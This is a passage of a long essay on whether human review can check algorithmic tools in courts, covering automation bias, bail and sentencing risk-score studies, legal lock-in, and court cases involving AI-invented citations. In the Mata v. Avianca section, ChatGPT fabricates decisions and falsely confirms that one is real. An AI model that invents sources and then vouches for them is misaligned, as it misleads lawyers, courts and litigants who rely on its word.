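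Green begins with evidence that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. They follow wrong recommendations, and when they override the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green also remarks in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Court attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have little time to review requests for default judgment, which a creditor can make when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond. They check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. In 10% the court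 should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. The court's review was manual, so automation bias doesn't explain these failures. Lack of time may well explain them, since the law students who reviewed the same files for the audit took 14 minutes on average.

The evidence on public officials is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) points out that until recently there was hardly any. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments on public-sector decisions, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against a special deference to machines, but it offers less reassurance about human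 review, because a reviewer who defers to algorithms and human experts equally is still a poor check on both.

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score for the family. A technical fault produced some wrong scores, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Green acknowledges this evidence. The staff could compare the score with other information about the family, which may be why they did better than people who see little besides the tool's answer.

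Green then argues that a requirement people can't meet does harm, because it legitimises flawed tools. An agency can buy a tool with known faults, leave them unfixed, and tell critics that an official will look at every result. Green's example is *Loomis*. If judges can't discount a score in the way the Wisconsin court asked, the court's written warnings mainly made COMPAS easier to accept.

Finally, when a wrong decision comes to light, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who approved it.

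### What the human is there to do

A court can't test whether human review works until it has defined the reviewer's purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers rarely define it. They use "human in the loop" to mean a person involved in a particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. They deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp the result, because the law so often produces such reviewers.

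"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles that a person overseeing an automated decision might have, including correcting the machine's errors, giving reasons for the result, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking the blame, and slowing things down. These roles can conflict. A judge who is there to correct errors needs time alone with the file, and perhaps shouldn't see the tool's answer until she has formed her own view. If she is there to give a tenant a human hearing, she needs time with the tenant. If she is there to slow things down, doing that well will frustrate a court manager who bought the tool to clear a backlog.

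Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers make this mistake when they assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the person's grasp of context with the machine's skill at repetition, and overlook the faults that the combination creates. In sixteen known crashes, for example, Tesla's driving software switched itself off less than a second before impact and left the driver in control. A person may handle strange debris on a road better than software does, but not with less than a second to react. Liability rules can encourage this design, because a manufacturer may escape some of the blame if a human was driving at the moment of the crash.

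Courts rarely need decisions that fast, as Crootof has noted elsewhere, and a judge can adjourn if the software fails. But the handover from software to judge can still go wrong. Suppose a tool sorts cases into those that need a full hearing and those that need only a quick look. If it puts a difficult tenancy case in the second group, the judge has five minutes for it and no indication that it needs more time.

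The three law professors disagree about machines. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes with horrific consequences. Their agreement about the trap is therefore harder to dismiss as hostility to technology.

In *Automation Bias in Public Administration* (2024), Hannah Ruschemeier, a German law professor, and Lukas Hondrich find a related fault in how the law classifies decisions. They argue that lawmakers treat decisions as either fully automated or human, and rely on the human ones to be fair and of good quality because a person makes them. A decision that an official makes on a machine's advice counts as human, although automation bias may have removed the qualities that justified classifying it that way. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, does not cover systems that only support a decision, according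 to *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, FernUniversität in Hagen's description of their research project. The *SCHUFA* judgment narrows this gap only for scores that strongly influence the decision.

*The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, a 2023 conference paper, warns that automation bias is more likely where people routinely make many similar decisions, and uses public job placement as an example. When all the advisers use the same program, one fault in it can affect all their clients, and the same is true of courts that share a program.

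A poster from the same project, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, proposes that a person must at least be able to verify the system's output. Whether a reviewer can do so depends on how complicated the checking is, her own ability, and her working conditions, and strength in one does not compensate for weakness in another. This seems right for courts. A judge with thirty years on the bench still can't verify a score if its formula is secret, or if the formula is published but she has only four minutes to check it.

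Ruschemeier and Hondrich overstate their case, though, if they mean that review adds nothing once automation bias is present. The students in Skitka's study still responded correctly to nearly half of the events on which their automated aid failed.

### Why a better tool can make review worse

The problem may not shrink as tools improve, because reviewers will come across errors less often. In an invented example, a tool gets 10 of 1,000 files wrong, and a reviewer spends six minutes on each file. On average, he works for ten hours between one error and the next. Each correct file gives him another reason to think that checking is a waste of time.

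Suppose he catches eight of the ten errors, or five, or one. In the last column, he also changes five correct answers to wrong ones.

| Errors caught | Errors that reach judgment | Hours of review per catch | Errors in total if he also spoils five correct files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 12.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 14 |

Without review, ten errors would reach judgment. If a reviewer corrects five of them but makes five correct decisions wrong, ten errors still reach judgment, after 100 hours of work. Even if the reviewer spoils no correct decisions, 100 hours is a lot of work to catch one error in a set of parking fines, though most people would think it worthwhile for prison sentences.

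Because the tool is now more accurate than the reviewer, there is a real danger that he will replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose the tool gets 10 files wrong and he would get 50 different files wrong on his own. If each file asks a yes-or-no question, they disagree on 60 files, and the tool is right on 50 of those. If he always overruled the tool when they disagreed, the number of errors would rise from 10 to 50. To do any good, he has to pick out the 10 disagreements in which he is right, but all 60 feel the same to him. Green argues more generally that overseeing an algorithm that predicts better than people do is harder than making the original prediction. A reviewer who notices how often the tool is right may sensibly stop trying to correct it.

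A more accurate tool can even lead to more errors reaching judgment. Suppose the court's previous tool got 40 files wrong, or one in every 25, and the reviewer caught 32 of them, so eight errors reached judgment. The new tool gets only ten wrong, but if it makes the reviewer so inattentive that he catches just one, nine errors reach judgment. This requires a steep fall in attention, because the court is no worse off if he catches at least two of the ten.

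Experiments on visual search suggest that attention does fall, though less steeply than that. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At a 30% miss rate, the invented court would miss three of the ten errors. Reviewers of legal files might do worse, because software has already marked the files as correct, whereas the searchers had no such prompt.

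Rare errors also prevent the reviewer from learning how far to trust the tool. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, observes that people learn whom to trust through experience. A tool used in court therefore has to make errors often enough to keep the judge alert, yet each error may harm a litigant.

### Law that stops developing

Crootof's main concern in that essay is another part of judges' work in common-law countries, developing the law as they decide cases. She thinks software could slow that development even if a judge still makes the final decision.

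Anyone who puts a rule into software has to settle questions the rule leaves open. Crootof cites an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. In the same scenario, programs that followed the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those that followed its intent issued 1.5. The version a city installs will probably stay in use for a long time, since changing it costs money and someone may lobby against the change. Drivers will see the tickets but not the choice behind them. A program that learned from past cases has a similar problem, because it keeps reproducing the attitudes of the people who decided them.

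A judge might not correct this because, Crootof argues, courts adopt these systems partly to reduce discretion and so expect overrides only in unusual cases. When public attitudes change, an outdated rule gives the wrong result in ordinary cases. For example, a tool might recommend long sentences for drug possession because courts used to impose them. A judge who now thinks all of those sentences are too long would have to override the tool every time, not just for exceptional defendants. If overriding the tool attracts more criticism than following it, she has a reason to follow it. After some years, she may no longer notice that its recommendations are outdated.

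Crootof concedes that lock-in is sometimes welcome. Societies make constitutions hard to change partly to guard against later temptation, and a court might likewise want to fix a protection for defendants in place. She also suggests remedies for unwanted lock-in, such as required updates with their own budget, and notes that Volokh would replace machine judges every three years.

Her argument seems stronger for risk scores and coded rules than for language models, which their makers replace often and which a court can instruct in plain English. Someone still has to notice when the instructions are out of date. Worledge and colleagues, who have built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court's default judgments, describe lock-in as an open problem for their own tool. They also give a reason to expect that it could make change easier. Several judges there are considering a stricter reading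 of the hearsay requirements, which would add work to manual review, and the time the assistant saves could offset that work.

### Making agencies prove that review works

Green instead proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution that wants the tool. Before adopting it, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision at all and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

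Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof. At present, a critic has to show, usually after the tool is in use, that officials are failing to catch its errors. Under the proposal, a court that wanted a drafting tool might first test its judges on drafts containing known mistakes. If they missed most of the mistakes, the court could no longer claim that their review made the tool safe. It would have to improve the review, justify the tool by its accuracy alone, or do without it.

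The proposal has drawbacks. Public pressure can end the use of a good tool, as it did with Flint's pipe-finding program. The proposal also holds new tools to a standard that existing practice has never met. Nobody made Los Angeles prove that four minutes of human review was enough, and those four-minute reviews would continue if the court kept an AI assistant out while it gathered evidence.

Democratic approval also creates a problem for courts, because a legislature that chooses judges' software may gain influence over their decisions. In England and Wales, a judge-led steering group avoids this problem, and the judiciary's pilots come close to the evidence that Green asks for, but there is no public vote.

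### What defenders of review can reply

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and answer that review can be redesigned. Crootof and colleagues agree, and point to railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have worked out how to govern people and machines together. "It's hard, but it's doable", they write. They recommend designing for tired and distracted operators, with warnings and enough time to act. Software can also help by linking each recommendation to the passage that supports it, as the Los Angeles assistant does. Green has no reason to object to a design that passes a proper test, but he would insist on testing it before a court buys the tool. A defender might let the court improve the review while already using the tool.

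Defenders can also say that a weak check is better than none. In the invented court, catching one error in ten helps, provided that the reviewer doesn't spoil more files than he fixes. Green's point about legitimacy complicates this. Suppose that officials working alone get 60 files in 1,000 wrong and a new tool gets 80 wrong. The agency buys the tool on the promise that reviewers will catch half its errors, which would leave 40. They catch only ten, which leaves 70. That is ten fewer errors than the tool would make unchecked, but ten more than officials made without it. The defender's comparison with an unchecked tool is the right one if the agency would have bought the tool anyway, perhaps because it was cheap, but Green's comparison with no tool is right if the promise of review persuaded the agency to buy it.

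Appeal offers a second check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's alertness. A losing party has a strong motive to find the mistake, and the court can concentrate on the few cases that people contest. This works best when the litigant has a lawyer and can see what went wrong. But defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases in Los Angeles, and people who never answered the claim are unlikely to appeal against the judgment. Crootof adds that a machine's errors may be hard to identify, and people can't appeal against mistakes they don't know about. An appeal judge who sees the same score or summary may also make the same mistake. Green also doubts that human review after the event is a reliable remedy.

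### Evidence that would decide between them

A court could test review by assigning closed files at random to judges working alone, to the tool alone, and to judges who see the tool's answer. Independent lawyers would first have to decide the right answers, with more time than a busy court has. The Los Angeles team did something similar when it had three law students assess each file and took the majority view. The test should also count the tool's correct answers that judges changed to wrong ones, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when judges' overrides of risk scores improve decisions and when they make them worse.

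The test would also need to run for months, with ordinary workloads and a realistic error rate. Most experiments include far more errors than a good tool would make. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, so it can't show how people behave after 990 right answers.

If judges using the tool made fewer errors than either the tool or judges alone, Green's claim that people can't review a tool's output effectively would be wrong for that tool and court. If they did no better than the tool alone, review would not be correcting errors, and its defenders would have to justify it by another role on Crootof and colleagues' list, such as protecting the litigant's dignity.

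No such trial could settle whether the promise of review leads agencies to buy bad tools. Researchers would have to compare the tools agencies bought with and without a rule requiring human oversight, and how accurate those tools were without a reviewer. Lock-in would take longer to study, because they would have to wait for the law to change and then measure how long each court took to update its software.

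## Whether judges defer to risk scores

Researchers have studied working judges' responses to risk scores more closely than their responses to any other automated advice. If judges mostly obey the scores, critics are right that human review is a weak safeguard for this important tool. Scores that judges mostly ignore do little harm, but they also add little of the accuracy that supporters of assisted judging hope for. In the field studies so far, judges often override the scores and outcomes change little. These findings offer limited reassurance, because none of the studies measures how often a wrong score led a judge to a decision she would not have made on her own.

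### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with real defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a short hearing and chooses between a signature bond (a promise to return to court) and cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks worked out PSA risk scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family from the defence lawyer.

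*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to follow it. The detailed statistical analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the study's first year.

It is harder to tell whether the risk score improved judges' decisions. Cash bail is unnecessary if the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, but nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead rely on the random assignment of cases to judges with or without the score. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is right, or unnecessary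 cash bail. If the share who rightly get a signature bond is one point higher in one group, the share who get unnecessary cash bail must therefore be one point lower.

Imai and colleagues' figures for new crimes show how this works:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
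| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

When the judge saw the PSA, signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points and unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points. Together, that is about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in either kind of error.

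They call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the table, without their adjustments, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 90 fewer errors per 1,000 cases to about 55 more. The trial can therefore rule out a very large effect on bail decisions, but not a moderate benefit or harm.

Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for this comparison because they lacked outcomes for some of the people for whom the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation. They still found that using the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, without significantly reducing the number of signature bonds that led to new crimes. Recommendations they generated from the same information with Llama 3, an open-source language model,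 were also too harsh.

This result depends partly on what counts as an error. If a defendant has a 40% risk of committing a new crime, cash bail will turn out to be unnecessary more often than not, although some judges would think the risk high enough to justify it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied the weight given to each kind of error. The judge was clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a new crime. The comparison was inconclusive at lower weights, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

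A judge who always followed the PSA would have made decisions as harsh as its recommendations, so it helped that the judge often departed from them. But Ben-Michael and colleagues did not find that the judge was especially good at choosing when to do so. They calculated that courts should show judges the PSA only in extreme cases, where a defendant has high scores and a warning for violence. Even that policy would have lowered the error rate by only one percentage point.

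*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the whole trial. Decisions shifted towards the recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

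They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA was poor at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seemed to make little difference, since only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail. If the second explanation is right, the unchanged crime figures are almost no evidence about over-reliance. Crime would have been about the same under a judge who followed random scores as under a careful judge, though the first would have treated many defendants unfairly.

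### One judge or several

Accounts of the trial differ on how many judges took part. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, write that there was only one, and Harvard's account also refers to a single judge. But Griffin and colleagues and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refer to "Commissioners", the judicial officers who hold these hearings. Both could be right if one commissioner heard the first-year cases and others heard later ones, but this is a guess.

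If one judge decided all 1,891 cases, they are a large sample of only that judge's decisions. The confidence interval would then describe only how that judge might decide other cases. A more trusting or more stubborn colleague could respond quite differently.

Raji and Liu raise another problem, which would remain even with many judges. A judge's response to one score may depend on the scores she saw before it, whereas the usual analysis treats cases as independent. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may settle on a way of working that does without it. If the court later gave her a score every time, she might come to rely on it. Raji and Liu also suggest that she may respond less after seeing the tool make mistakes, or when it labels more people high-risk than she can deal with. Imai and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using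 only each person's first arrest, and report evidence in their appendix that the cases were independent.

### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Kentucky

Studies of whole states include many more judges but do not assign scores at random. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as drug offences and larceny. The state wanted judges to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The economists compared sentences before and after the score was introduced. They also compared defendants with scores just above and just below the state's cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison.

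Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they often overrode the recommendations, the scores' influence declined over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Age explains part of this. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but many judges are more lenient with young defendants because they see them as less blameworthy. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high score may therefore agree entirely with the prediction.

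Some overrides were harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied, which may reflect bias. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that full compliance would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which is doubtful if judges imprison people for reasons the score leaves out.

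In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without cash bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Bail decisions changed markedly at first, but the number of people released rose only a little, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose somewhat. The law introduced the mandatory score and the default together, so comparing bail decisions before and after the law can't easily separate their effects.

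In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright, another economist, found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new default more than judges elsewhere. Racial gaps in bail therefore grew, although the default was the same for everyone.

In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail considerably more likely in borderline cases. She thinks this may be because judges can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime. This would be deference without automation bias, since the judge need not think the tool is right. It would also be hard to correct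 by training judges about the tool's errors.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

If judges override a risk score because they have information that the score leaves out, their overrides should lead to better decisions than following the score would. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), using bail decisions by 62 judges. Because the court assigned cases at random, they could make the same kind of comparison between judges as Kleinberg and colleagues made in their study of New York bail.

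Only a minority of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. In an earlier working-paper version, Angelova and colleagues put this minority at about 10%, which would be roughly six judges. They reported that most of the others did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues then searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good sign that someone will abscond. The evidence about what the successful judges did differently is only suggestive because there were so few of them.

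Under-reliance seems to be the larger problem in this court, because most judges replaced good advice with worse decisions of their own. In Dane County, the judge imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool would have, so a similar willingness to override it did less harm.

### Laboratory studies and pooled results

In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same cases and know how each one turned out. Ben Green, who later argued against relying on human review, ran one such experiment with Yiling Chen, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked several hundred online workers to predict whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some workers saw a risk score and others did not.

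Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score itself. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. The participants were not judges and read only a short description of each defendant, so they had little independent knowledge they could use to correct the score.

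Other laboratory participants have shown little deference to algorithmic advice. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in just 7% of cases after seeing the advice. That figure includes cases where people already agreed with the advice, so it understates the influence on those who disagreed.

In an experiment published in 2020, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave invented cases to 340 judges. The same risk information made the judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. However, nobody went to prison as a result, and the judges did not have to defend their decisions to a defendant or an appeal court.

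Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. The use of risk tools was associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). For a court that had jailed 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean jailing about 30%. But the tools may not have caused these differences. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall evidence as weak. A county that adopts a risk tool often wants to jail fewer people anyway, and may introduce other reforms at the same time. The meta-analysis also can't show whether judges over-relied on the scores, since incarceration could fall whether they used the scores carefully or obeyed them.

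### Does this show that judges do not over-rely?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County, and the scores' declining influence in Virginia. They also ask for longer studies of how judges' behaviour changes.

They are right that judges do not simply do what the tool recommends. The override rates rule that out, and if judges had been growing more deferential, the scores' influence in Virginia should have increased over time, but it declined. Still, a judge can override a tool in many cases and over-rely on it in others.

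Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in Dane County who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. But as Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their figures, the judge's decisions seem to have matched 70% of the recommendations that the judge had not seen and about 75% of those that the judge had. On either reading, most of the agreement would have occurred even if the judge had not seen the recommendations, because many cases are easy. For example, a judge would tend to release a defendant with no record, and the tool would tend to recommend it.

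When the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the PSA's recommendation, seeing it sometimes changed the decision, but not always. If the judge would have disagreed in 30% of cases, and seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, the judge switched to the recommendation in nearly one in five of those cases. If the 70% agreement rate instead describes cases in which the judge saw the PSA, the share is about one in six. Both figures assume that seeing the PSA never moved the judge away from its recommendation.

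The judge saw the PSA in 948 cases, so 5.6 points is about 53 decisions that switched between a signature bond and cash bail. Each switch either corrected an error or caused one, but the confidence interval for errors is so wide that most of the 53 could have been improvements or most could have been mistakes. If about half were mistakes, the average error rate would barely change, but about 26 people would have received a worse decision because the judge saw a score.

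Showing the judge the PSA may have changed bail decisions in ways that cancelled out in the total. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, with and without the PSA. But when the PSA was shown, the share of women who got one rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues treat the evidence of a difference between the sexes as only suggestive, and it may be due to chance. Similarly, in a 2017 study of Pennsylvania's parole board, Richard Berk found that computer forecasts left the overall release rate about the same but appeared to change which prisoners the board released.

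It is also unclear why the scores' influence declined in Virginia and Kentucky. Judges may have sensibly adjusted after learning that the scores gave them little information, or they may have returned to habits that the scores could have improved. Angelova and colleagues' results make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

Judges don't appear to treat risk scores as orders, but nobody appears to have measured how often they accept wrong scores. Evidence of over-reliance is lacking partly because studies were not designed to find it.

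### Online workers and professional judges

Much of the laboratory evidence for automation bias comes from people with no training in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked into why experiments on AI advice produce conflicting results. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

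Five of the studies that found bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks outside their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias may come from participants who have no reason to check the advice properly. Someone paid a small fixed sum per task earns more by agreeing quickly.

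The pattern is encouraging for judges, but the count is unreliable. Ziadeh and Knoche list one of the nine studies twice, and their totals by participant type add up to ten. The experts also differed from the online workers in motivation and in the tasks they did, so something other than expertise may have protected them from over-reliance. A judge with forty hearings in a day has the expertise but may lack the time to use it, and in that respect she may be more like an online worker than an expert in a study.

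Experts' confidence can also lead them to reject a score they should accept. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied overrode an algorithm that was better than they were. Skeem and colleagues' experiment shows that judges don't necessarily use risk information evenly. So laboratory studies of lay people probably exaggerate how readily judges accept a score, but they can't show that judges know when to reject one.

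The comparison also covers only advice that a judge can weigh against other evidence. At a bail hearing, the judge has the police account and can see the defendant, and the score is a number from one to six. Language models produce paragraphs of reasons, which may be more persuasive than a score and take longer to check.

### A trial with known wrong scores

Researchers could adapt Dane County's design to measure over-reliance without deceiving anyone. Clerks calculated the PSA by searching online records, and people who do this by hand sometimes miss a conviction or count one twice. Auditors could recalculate every score after the hearings and identify the cases in which an error changed the recommendation. The judge received the printout in only half of all cases, so researchers could compare decisions made with the wrong recommendations to decisions made without them.

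Suppose that slips had produced wrong recommendations of cash bail for 100 defendants, and that the judge would impose cash bail on 30 of them without seeing the recommendation and 50 after seeing it. The judge alone would decide 70 cases correctly, and the wrong advice would lead the judge to get 20 of those 70 wrong, so the rate of over-reliance would be about 29%. The same comparison for correct recommendations would show how often the judge wrongly rejected advice. The faulty child-abuse scores in Allegheny County were a natural version of this test, except that nobody had randomly hidden the scores from some of the staff.

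Such a trial would need about 90 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 50%. If slips led to a wrong recommendation in one of every hundred cases, the trial would need about 18,000 cases, nearly ten times as many as in the interim analysis of Dane County.

A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, so the court would also need to know how comparable defendants behaved. It could estimate this by assigning cases at random to strict and lenient judges, as in the New York bail study. To address Raji and Liu's objection, some judges would have to see the score in every case, some in half and some in none. The Access to Justice Lab (2018) planned further PSA trials in several Utah counties, and pooling trials like these would at least increase the number of judges studied.

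Auditors who find that a clerk's mistake may have put someone in jail can't ethically wait until the trial ends to report it. They would have to check scores within days and send any wrong ones back to the court. The defendant would then get a new hearing, but the correction might also make the judge trust later scores less.

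## Fabricated citations and withdrawn rulings

Unlike a risk score, text from a language model can go out under a judge's or lawyer's name, and whoever signs it is responsible for every statement in it. Since 2023, courts have issued more than two thousand decisions about documents, mostly filings but also a few rulings, that contained law or facts a model had apparently made up. These incidents show how people come to sign text that nobody has checked, but not how often this happens.

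### From Mata to Ayinde

*Mata v. Avianca* began as a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to look for authorities to oppose a motion to dismiss. The resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, but LoDuca did not read the cases it cited before signing.

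When Avianca's lawyers and the court could not find the decisions, the two lawyers who had cited them filed what they said were copies. ChatGPT had generated those too. Schwartz had also asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name was on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Castel imposed the sanctions partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

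Castel attached one invented case, *Varghese*, to his ruling as an example, with a watermark warning against citing it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added its full text, including links to other invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both databases replaced the text with an image within days. Only one other court has since cited *Varghese*, in a ruling about the danger of invented cases.

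In June 2025 the English High Court dealt with two such cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against a London council. She denied relying on AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for accurate legal research. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

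### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of these cases. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He leaves out accusations that no court accepted, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation.

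The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, which sells legal data. That is about five new entries a day since May, though Charlotin may add some decisions long after courts issue them.

Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. By Vaquill AI's count, 18 of the entries involving lawyers date from 2023 and 2024 combined, 207 from 2025, and 361 from 2026 through early October. Some record only a warning or an order to explain rather than a sanction, and Charlotin marks a professional sanction in 116 of the 587.

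Other counts are lower. In early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The three sources may define such cases differently, but the gaps suggest that even published decisions are hard to count. The federal courts have no national count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knew of incidents "anecdotally" but did not systematically track them.

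### Two withdrawn federal rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain, and their letters are the most detailed accounts so far of how judges' chambers come to issue such rulings.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, was handling a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. In a letter, Neals (2025) writes that a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without telling anyone, although both his chambers and the law school prohibited this. Draft opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a check with citation software. An early draft in the CorMedix case went onto the public docket by mistake on 30 June, before that review.

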